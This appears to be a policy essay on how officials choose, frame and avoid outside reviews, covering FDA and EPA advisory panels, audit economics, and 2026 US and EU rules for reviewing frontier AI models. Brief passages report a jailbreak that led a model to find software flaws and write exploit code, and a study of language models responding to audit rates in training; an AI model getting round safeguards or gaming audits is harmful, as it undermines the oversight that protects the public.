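A 1972 law requires US advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view. To check whether the committees are balanced, Feinstein and Hemel randomly sampled 2,500 of the 334,248 people who served on them between 1997 and 2017. They found enough political donations to estimate the views of 1,081 people in the sample.

Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. On a scale from about −2 (the most liberal donors) to 2 (the most conservative), new members under a president like George W. Bush were 0.611 points further right than those under a president like Barack Obama. This is about the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The 57 percent of members without enough recorded donations may be less political,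 so the swing among all members could be smaller.

The advisory committee on childhood lead poisoning shows how new members can affect the advice. In 1991 the CDC followed the committee's recommendation to lower the threshold for intervention from 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood to 10. In 2002 a senior CDC scientist said that the committee would probably recommend a still lower level. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary under Bush, then rejected three people CDC officials had nominated. His appointees included an expert witness for manufacturers in lawsuits over lead paint, and a doctor who acknowledged that someone from the lead industry had chosen his name.

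In 2005 the committee acknowledged harm below 10 micrograms but recommended keeping the threshold. It argued, perhaps reasonably, that officials should focus on the worst-affected children and that nobody had shown interventions at lower levels worked. In 2012, after Thompson's appointees had left, the committee recommended 5 micrograms and the department agreed. Scientists had learned more by then, so the new members may not explain the whole change.

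#### The peptide panel

The compounding committee had six vacancies, including the chair and the consumer representative, when the FDA announced the peptide meeting, according to Public Citizen. Earlier committees had consisted mostly of academics, who voted against several peptides. ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) reported that the member list the FDA published in June included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides. One charged $500 for consultations on peptides and hormones. Another was a state senator who worked at his family's compounding pharmacy and whose mother, a member of Congress, had asked Kennedy to relax the restrictions.

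HealthDay (2026) quoted a biologist who said Kennedy seemed to have "stacked the committee". Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, said a reputable panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the vote. Kennedy's department replied that the members had gone through the same ethics review as all candidates for FDA committees, and that it had removed anyone who could not meet the requirements. But RAPS reported that FDA staff had also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. In the week of the meeting, the FDA added several experts, including academics without ties to the industry.

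The FDA's scientists recommended against all seven peptides, but the committee supported six of them. Four passed by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention, one by 7 to 4, and one by 8 to 5. The committee rejected the other by 7 votes to 6.

These margins are small enough that the choice of members could have decided the result. PBS NewsHour's *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access* (2026) reports that at least seven panelists had financial ties to the industry. Without three of the yes votes, none of the six peptides would have won a majority. The vote totals do not show how the members with ties voted, but PBS NewsHour reported that members with academic backgrounds mostly voted no.

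The case fits the pattern in Feinstein and Hemel's data. A political appointee disagreed with career scientists, and a committee with many new members gave him support that the staff would not give. But Kennedy's department could argue that the earlier committees were one-sided too, because few of their members prescribed peptides. A practising physician may know things about patients that a university researcher does not. The FDA could have learned these things by inviting such physicians to testify, without giving people who sell peptides a vote.

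#### Panels outside the standing committees

In 2025, the FDA's standing committees met less often, and the agency's leaders bypassed them on several subjects. Makary convened separate "expert panels" instead. The FDA lists five held between May and December, on talc, infant formula, hormone therapy for menopause, antidepressants in pregnancy and testosterone therapy.

*The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2025) reports that Makary handpicked the 12 experts on the menopause panel. The panel recommended removing the boxed warnings from hormone therapy, and officials announced a few months later that they would. Zuckerman, who runs a non-profit think tank and once investigated FDA policy for Congress, argues that such panels lack diversity of opinion and thorough reviews of the evidence. The FDA promoted the panels as "independent panels of scientific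 experts", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills.

In April 2025, the FDA limited the role of company employees on its regular committees, saying it wanted to reduce perceived industry influence and give patients and caregivers a stronger voice. That aim is sensible but hard to reconcile with the peptide panel a year later.

In September 2026, the FDA invited applications for vacancies across its committees, with a separate notice for consumer representatives, and said it wanted the latest science, practical experience and fresh perspectives. This could widen the pool again, because open applications make it easier for qualified people the agency doesn't already know to come forward. But FDA officials still choose among the applicants, so the appointments will be better evidence of a wider pool than the announcement is.

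#### Members who disagree with the person who chose them

Officials cannot fully control a panel by choosing its members. In 2018 Wheeler replaced five of the seven members of the EPA's air-quality panel and dissolved a larger group of specialists that advised it on particulate pollution. Several of his appointees had doubted that cleaner air would bring the health benefits that EPA staff expected. As Wheeler might have hoped, the new panel criticised the staff's assessment that long-term exposure to these particles probably causes cancer. But it also asked him to bring back the specialists or appoint a similar group, which he refused to do.

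The panel under George W. Bush was even less helpful to the appointee running the EPA. Its new members had donated to more conservative candidates than their predecessors had, yet in 2007 the panel and the EPA's staff both suggested a limit on ozone as low as 60 parts per billion. The EPA's head overruled them and chose 75.

### What question to ask

An official can also limit a committee's subject. The Defense Department has had a committee on women in the armed forces since 1951. In April 1993 the head of the Air Force told it that opening bombers and fighters to women would be a mistake. The committee recommended opening them anyway, and Les Aspin, Clinton's defense secretary, adopted the substance of its advice within days. Feinstein and Hemel count this as a case of a committee offsetting resistance from career officers. As a congressman, Aspin had opposed such restrictions on women,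 so he might have decided the same way without the committee, but its support probably made the decision easier to defend.

The Bush administration let the committee's charter expire in 2002 and replaced it a month later. The old charter let the committee advise on the "full range of matters" affecting women in the services. The new one limited it to subjects that officials specified, so it could no longer raise a subject they preferred to avoid. The department also cut the committee's membership from about 35 to at most 15 and its support staff from 30 to six.

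The wording of a question also affects whether members vote on evidence or on values. The peptide committee had to vote on whether pharmacies should be allowed to use each ingredient. One member, an executive at a pharmacy services company, voted yes on the first peptide and said it was time to return the decision to patients, physicians and pharmacists. Someone could hold that view about who should decide and still agree with the FDA's scientists that the evidence was poor. Voting first on whether the evidence showed the peptide to be safe, and then on whether to allow it, would have separated the two issues.

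Officials can also cite a panel's advice without having asked it a question. Makary said the hormone therapy label change was "based on" the 2025 panel, but the agency had not asked the panel a question, RAPS reported, citing an article by Daval and Kesselheim. Without a set question or a vote, an official can quote whichever panelist agrees with the decision and ignore the rest.

### What to publish

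Reviewers can judge only the evidence they receive. The committee on family detention clashed with career staff at the immigration agency, and it was these staff, rather than political appointees, who limited the review. According to one committee member, the agency tried to prohibit discussion of certain sensitive topics and restricted access to documents, so the committee relied partly on court filings and information from non-governmental organisations.

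Publication also lets outsiders judge the reviewers. The FDA posted its scientists' assessments and the list of members more than three weeks before the peptide meeting, so journalists could investigate the members' businesses and report the disagreement with the staff before the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that the FDA received more than 1,900 public comments before the meeting. Criticism may have led the FDA to add independent academics. By contrast, in mid-July the agency had still not disclosed the members of another panel, which was to consider the melanoma treatment RP1.

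The FDA's expert panels of 2025 gave outsiders less to examine than its advisory committees do. According to RAPS, critics said the FDA did not have to provide briefing documents for these panels or give the same notice as for an advisory committee. Viewers of a livestreamed discussion cannot easily tell whether the panelists have left out an important study.

The FDA now publishes its rejection letters, but they do not replace a public meeting. Lurie told KFF Health News that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, whereas a committee meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides.

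### Avoiding review by relabelling or splitting a decision

People can sometimes escape review by changing what they call an activity. For example, sellers often label peptides "for research use only", even though customers may inject them, because the FDA does not regulate research chemicals.

US agencies have similar opportunities when they face review themselves. The White House reviews significant regulations before agencies issue them, and for most of the past three decades the main numerical threshold has been an annual economic effect of $100 million. An agency planning a rule with an effect of $150 million could split it into two rules of $75 million each. In *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013), the law professor Jennifer Nou argued that agencies can protect their decisions from White House review by making it harder to carry out. For example, they can issue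 guidance instead of a regulation or time their submissions strategically.

Her argument is about what agencies can do, so it does not establish how often they do it. An agency may also have good reasons to split a rule or issue guidance. One way to look for avoidance would be to compare the number of rules just below the $100 million threshold with the number just above it. If many more fell just below, agencies would probably be adjusting either the rules or their estimates. This test would miss cases in which an agency issued guidance or dropped the policy. It could also work for other numerical triggers, such as the compute thresholds in AI laws.

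The FDA's expert panels may be another example of relabelling. Daval and Kesselheim say the apparent switch from advisory committees to expert panels "raises questions about their lawfulness" under the 1972 law. If an agency can avoid that law's requirements for balance and openness by calling a committee something else, the requirements do little to constrain it.

The peptide case also shows how officials can act before a formal process is complete. Adding to the list of ingredients that pharmacies may use requires a formal regulation, with a period for public comment. Without waiting for one, Kennedy's department announced an interim policy of taking no enforcement action against pharmacies and physicians that compound six unapproved peptides under certain conditions, according to RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking*. Patients can therefore receive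 the peptides before the public has commented on a proposed regulation. The department could still change its policy after the comments, but by then pharmacies and patients would have something to lose.

### Which safeguards remove which levers

Four common safeguards each restrict some of these choices:

| Safeguard | Lever it restricts | What officials can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger with a set time for review | Whether and when to refer | Choose friendly members, narrow the question, or relabel the decision |
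| Independent appointment of reviewers | Whom to ask | Avoid calling the panel, or withhold evidence from it |
| Questions published in advance | What question to ask | Openly choose a question that favours one answer |
| Published reasons for not referring | Whether to refer | Give a stock reason that nobody checks |

A fixed trigger is not enough if the same official also appoints the reviewers. The law required consultation on both air pollution and peptides, and in both cases the dispute shifted to who sat on the panel. Without a fixed trigger, an official who expects an unwelcome answer can avoid consulting even an independent panel, so the two safeguards work best together.

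Legislators can make appointments somewhat more independent by reserving seats. The law on the EPA's air-quality panel requires at least one physician, one member of the National Academy of Sciences and one person from a state pollution agency. One of the two members Wheeler kept in 2018 filled the physician's seat and later defended the staff's work on particulate pollution. But four of Wheeler's five new members came from state agencies in Republican-controlled states, so reserved seats still leave the official a lot of choice. A stronger rule would require the official to choose members from a list nominated by an outside scientific body.

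Published questions are most useful if they appear early enough for outsiders to object to the wording. Officials should publish the staff's assessment and the evidence at the same time, which none of the four safeguards requires. To prevent relabelling, legislators can define the trigger by what a decision does. For example, they could require the same consultation whenever the health department allows pharmacies to sell an unapproved ingredient, whether by regulation or by promising not to enforce the law.

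## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

An official who uses the referral power honestly still has to decide which cases deserve a review. A short calculation can help by comparing the harm a review is likely to prevent with its likely cost.

### The referral inequality

The calculation needs six estimates:

- p, the chance that the deployment is unacceptable
- d, the extra chance that outside reviewers catch an unacceptable deployment and stop it, compared with what would happen without them
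- H, the harm avoided if they stop it
- C, the cost of the review, including delay
- f, the chance that they wrongly block a good deployment
- B, the benefit lost if they do

The official should refer the case if

p × d × H > C + (1 − p) × f × B

A review is worth its cost when the average harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the review plus the average loss from blocking good deployments.

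Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unacceptable deployment would do $50 million of harm and that nobody else is checking it. An outside review costs $0.5 million, has a 60 percent chance of stopping an unacceptable deployment, and has a 5 percent chance of blocking a good one worth $10 million. If p is the probability that the deployment is unacceptable, the review is worth its cost when 30p > 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p), in millions of dollars. This holds when p is above about 3.3 percent, so the review is worth its cost even if the deployment has a 96 percent chance of being fine.

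*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that doctors use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to test a patient. They also use a second, higher threshold, above which the test is pointless because they should treat the patient whatever the result. Similarly, some deployments are so risky that the official should stop them without a review, because reviewers would miss 40 percent of bad cases and even a favorable review would leave too much risk. With the invented numbers, this applies when the chance that a deployment is bad is above about 31 percent.

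Officials who rely on intuition to decide which cases to refer may set the threshold far too high, as doctors may do when treating tuberculosis. Calculations suggest that doctors should treat a patient for one common form of the disease if the chance of having it is above 2 or 3 percent, but most said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent, perhaps because they feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by doing nothing. In a survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, still well below the 52.5 percent they gave intuitively. The doctors may be considering something real that the formula leaves out.

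### What moves the threshold

Each row of this table changes one of the invented numbers and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Refer if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| The company can reverse the deployment after $5 million of harm | 29% |
| Nobody can stop the harm, which reaches $500 million | 0.3% |
| In-house review is already good, so d falls to 0.1 | 18% |
| Reviewers are scarce, so C rises to $2.5 million | 9.8% |
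| Reviewers are stricter, so f rises to 0.2 | 7.8% |

Irreversibility makes the largest difference. If a company can withdraw a faulty system within a day, a review prevents only one day of harm. Doctors' choices about hypothetical hospital patients with HIV follow the same pattern. According to de Rooij and colleagues, the choices implied that a stable patient needed a rapid tuberculosis test if the chance of tuberculosis was above 8.2 percent. For an unstable patient, who might not survive a missed diagnosis, the threshold was 0.08 percent.

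Delay can also be valuable when a decision is irreversible. Economists call the value of what people learn by postponing such a decision quasi-option value. Suppose a release would bring $10 million if the system is good and cost $50 million if it is bad, and the chance that it is bad is 10 percent. Releasing it now is worth $4 million on average. If waiting three months costs $1 million and reveals for certain whether the system is bad, waiting is worth $8 million on average. The OECD notes that this argument applies only if there is an opportunity to learn more during the delay.

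A good in-house team lowers d because it would have caught many of the problems that an outside review finds. If the team catches 80 percent of bad deployments alone and 90 percent with outside help, d is only 0.1. d is hard to estimate, and an alignment rate cannot be used in its place because alignment rates do not measure influence.

When reviewers are scarce, reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed, so C should include the value of the review that isn't done. It is easier to rank the cases by expected net benefit per week of reviewers' time and start at the top. A one-week review worth $1 million should come before a four-week review worth $2 million.

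Ranking cases by the benefit of a review can produce a different order from ranking them by past trouble. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee and tend to prioritise those with high past injury rates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied randomly assigned OSHA inspections and found that each prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, so a regulator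 that cannot estimate d can still gain a lot from good estimates of p and H.

### When the developer reports its own risk

We have assumed so far that the official knows p. In practice, the developer often supplies the estimate and can avoid a review by giving a low one.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses a similar problem. Two people agree to share the risk of an uncertain income, but only one of them will see how large it is. The other can learn its size only through a costly audit. They agree in advance on the payments and on which incomes require an audit. Once the income arrives, the person who sees it announces whether there will be an audit.

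The payment must be the same for every income that does not lead to an audit. Otherwise the informed person would always claim the unaudited income with the lowest payment. When an audit is due, the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed payment, or the informed person would not ask for the audit. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract uses audits only when income is below a cutoff.

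This contract looks like an ordinary loan. Suppose a borrower owes $100,000. If she earns $150,000, she repays the loan and nobody inspects her accounts. If she earns $60,000, she declares bankruptcy, pays $5,000 for an audit and gives the lender $50,000. She cannot gain by claiming $60,000 when she earned $150,000, because the claim would trigger an audit and expose her.

In Townsend's model, a borrower benefits from claiming a low income, and that claim triggers an audit. A developer similarly benefits from claiming a low risk. A rule that refers only deployments that developers report as risky therefore subjects honest developers to review and misses dishonest ones. By Townsend's logic, the regulator should check the low-risk claims, but checking all of them along with the reported risks would mean reviewing every deployment.

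Townsend showed that random audits can do better than his own fixed rule, and he called this a "major criticism" of it. If an audit is certain, a liar is sure to lose, so the auditor can save money by making audits slightly less likely without making lying worthwhile. Mookherjee and Png established in 1989 that random auditing is better than fixed rules more generally, as Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) recount in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*.

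### How many unreferred cases to sample

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer saves $0.2 million by understating its risk and avoiding a referral. The regulator audits a random share q of the unreferred cases. An audit exposes a false report with a chance of 0.8, and the penalty is $5 million. Lying does not pay if

q × 0.8 × $5 million ≥ $0.2 million

so the regulator has to sample at least 5 percent of unreferred cases. If each audit costs $0.5 million, this comes to $25,000 per unreferred case, far less than reviewing them all. A higher rate would cost more without deterring this developer any further. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) likewise concludes that a tax authority should audit with the lowest probability that deters false reports.

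The required rate rises with the gain from lying. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) use the same condition in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which models people who claim benefits or credit. They show that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditor worse off. If the auditor cannot raise the penalty, it can reward honesty instead. The tax scheme in *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) gives people a refund if the evidence does not contradict their payments. A regulator could similarly promise developers faster handling of future applications if their low-risk reports prove correct.

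The 5 percent rate works only if the developer's main gain from lying is avoiding the expense of a review. A developer that knows its product is unacceptable has much more to gain. Suppose it would earn $10 million from the deployment, and an honest report would lead to a review with a 0.6 chance of stopping it. Lying then gains the developer $6.2 million on average. Even if exposure costs it both the penalty and the $10 million, the regulator would have to sample about 52 percent of unreferred cases to deter it. Sampling a few percent can keep developers honest about ordinary risks, but deterring one from hiding a serious problem requires whistleblowers or much larger penalties.

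Frequent audits with small penalties may work better than rare audits with huge ones, although in theory the two deter equally well. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this on language models in training. The researchers audited between 2 and 20 percent of the models' answers and adjusted the penalty to keep the expected punishment the same. For each tenfold increase in the audit rate, the models' answers won about 4 percentage points more of their comparisons, according to a separate judge. The result may not apply to companies, because a company can read about a penalty in advance, whereas a model in training learns from penalties it has received. But a company may go bankrupt before it pays a huge fine, which is another reason to prefer frequent audits.

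### Combining warning signs with random checks

Insurers face the same choice with suspicious claims. Dionne and colleagues studied car insurance claims at a large European insurer, where an investigation cost €280, the average claim was €1,284 and about 8 percent of claims were fraudulent. If the insurer only wanted to recover its money, it would investigate a claim when the chance of fraud was above 280 ÷ 1,284, or 22 percent. The researchers scored each claim by its warning signs and calculated the cheapest cutoff. At that cutoff, the insurer would investigate 9 percent of all claims, including 67 percent of the fraudulent ones and 4 percent of the honest ones, and the cost of fraud would fall by 41 percent. This is a calculation from past claims, so the insurer might save less in practice.

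That figure leaves out deterrence. Dionne and colleagues show that the insurer should also investigate some claims on which it expects to lose money, because the prospect of an investigation discourages other people from cheating. They conclude that the insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A regulator that judged random audits only by the problems they found would similarly overlook their deterrent effect.

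Audits are also hard to sustain when they work, because if everyone reports honestly, the audits find nothing and the regulator is tempted to stop paying for them. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) therefore requires the government to commit to an audit rate before companies make their choices, and to be able to collect its fines. Another solution is to delegate control of the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, found that a government that delegated tax audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme could do as well as one that had committed in advance.

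Random checks change behaviour in some settings. In California, random safety inspections cut injury rates by 9.4 percent, and the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reports no evidence that inspected firms employed fewer people as a result.

The evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat is less encouraging. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants by adding randomly chosen inspections. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that an inspection the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, so most plants had little to fear from an extra visit. A regulator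 should therefore use most of its reviews on cases with warning signs and keep a small random sample to deter false reports and find problems that show no warning signs.

### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows p for a new kind of system. A random sample of unreferred cases would provide an estimate, but slowly. The regulator would need about 90 sampled cases with no unacceptable ones to be 95 percent confident that p was below 3.3 percent, and by then the technology might have changed. Until then, the regulator can more easily judge whether p could plausibly be above the threshold than estimate it exactly. There is also little evidence on d. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives a procedure for measuring how an AI auditor's success depends on access, data and compute, which could replace some of the guesswork.

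A company making this calculation for itself will probably leave out harm to other people. If only $5 million of the $50 million in harm would fall on the company, its threshold rises from 3.3 percent to 29 percent. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) illustrates this problem by modeling insurance for service providers that keep people able to take over from AI. In the model, an audit of the provider is worth nothing to the insurer, something to the provider and most to the provider's clients, who do not decide whether it happens. This is a reason for lawmakers to set the trigger for review instead of leaving it to the company or its insurer.

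The inequality also leaves out the value of a review that confirms a deployment is good. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that customers and investors can rely on one credible outside assessment instead of each conducting their own. If this benefit were worth $0.3 million per review, the threshold in the example would fall from 3.3 to 2.3 percent. But people might trust a careless review just as much and therefore use a dangerous system more.

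Finally, outside reviewers may make the same mistakes as the developer. Suppose the in-house team catches 60 percent of bad deployments. If outsiders catch 60 percent of the rest, d is 0.24 and the threshold is 8 percent. If they use the developer's tests and miss the same problems, d is zero and no value of p justifies the review.

Reviewers may also have a financial reason to agree with the developer. In Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen half of the 473 plants in their experiment, paid these auditors from a central fund and had someone else recheck 20 percent of their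 readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment cannot show whether any one of them would have been enough.

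## Legal triggers for reviewing frontier AI models

Until 2026, outsiders in the United States reviewed frontier models mainly when developers invited them. That year, lawmakers and officials began writing rules for these reviews and chose very different triggers.

| Law, order or bill | Status in late 2026 | What sets off an outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | The calendar: once a year from 2028, for developers above a compute and a revenue threshold |
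| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced in July 2026 | The calendar: at least every six months for the largest developers, plus extra reviews on an official's order |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | The calendar: twice a year |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Signed in June 2026 | A secret test of cyber capabilities, with voluntary participation |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The company's choice |
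| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | The company's choice |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Nothing: developers publish their own assessments |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Training compute or designation by the European Commission, with exceptions |

### Company size and the calendar

Illinois was the third state to pass a broad safety law for frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to assess the risks of their own models and publish the results, but do not require an outside check. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully answer that none were. Illinois copied most of this template and added a compulsory audit, which neither earlier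 law requires, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) requires some AI companies to hire an independent auditor once a year. The requirement applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

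The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the act, mainly by publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework has to cover "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But the company writes the framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed it even if it was weak. The audit also does not have to come before any particular release, so a company that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits.

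The act bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors at random.

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), would go further for the biggest companies. It uses the same compute threshold, then sorts developers into categories by two financial conditions covering the previous three years. A developer has to meet both conditions to fall into a category.

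| Category | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus an IVO assessment at least every six months |

The six-monthly assessment is more demanding than the audit. A licensed IVO has to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official could also order a review at any time, for example after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. If an IVO concluded that new information had overturned its earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to report this.

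The IVO requirement would begin at least a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If no credible organisation applied, the six-monthly assessments would never start. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, Khan (2026) asks why a law should depend on private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to start sooner, and the companies would not be paying them.

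A month earlier, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan. Kalkar and colleagues report that IVOs would also conduct audits twice a year under this draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license the IVOs. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state rules before the federal reviewers are ready, there may be no required review of these models in the meantime.

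### Selection by the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

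Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The original version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or officials define "covered" too narrowly.

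Outsiders cannot check how narrow the definition is. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

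Formally, this is external review because the developer still decides whether to release the model. But two cases in the summer of 2026 made it look more like a regulator's own assessment.

#### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

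On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

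The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including a competitor's, could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in that result. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so outsiders could not properly compare the two sides' reasons.

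Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, but it does not show the government was wrong to worry. Testers can miss a jailbreak that someone else discovers after release, so a review system needs a way to reopen cases.

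#### GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

OpenAI appears to have been legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's newest models offline. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm Stratfor, also says that OpenAI acted under government pressure. Two cases do not establish a general practice, but they gave other developers good reason to treat a request as an order.

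### Voluntary review

California's SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not require anyone to use one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this explicitly for companies that develop, deploy or operate AI. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation.

The main incentive is legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's pilot programme lets the state approve up to five IVOs and offers verified companies similar "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for IVOs.

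These incentives attract companies that expect to pass. A company that suspects a serious problem has good reason to avoid an audit, because the findings could help someone sue it. Voluntary schemes can still train reviewers and test their methods before lawmakers make review compulsory.

### When officials could block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Any order would have to describe the source of the risk and the conditions for lifting the suspension, and a final order would also have to give the factual basis for the decision. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

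Anthropic's own bill, which it had circulated in Congress, became public in October 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The harm would have to reach 50 deaths or $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government would also have to prove the risk to a court, and that evaluators would not need a licence.

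This is more restrictive than the system Anthropic proposed in June, which Khan describes as similar to aviation regulation, with a government power to block or reverse deployments that failed testing. Requiring proof in court protects developers from arbitrary decisions. But if judges read "imminent" narrowly, officials might have to wait until someone was preparing an attack, even if reviewers had already shown that the model could help with one.

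### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

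A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it and reduce the risks, but the act does not require outsiders to carry out the evaluation. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, does call for independent external evaluators. It has two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full risk assessment.
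- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

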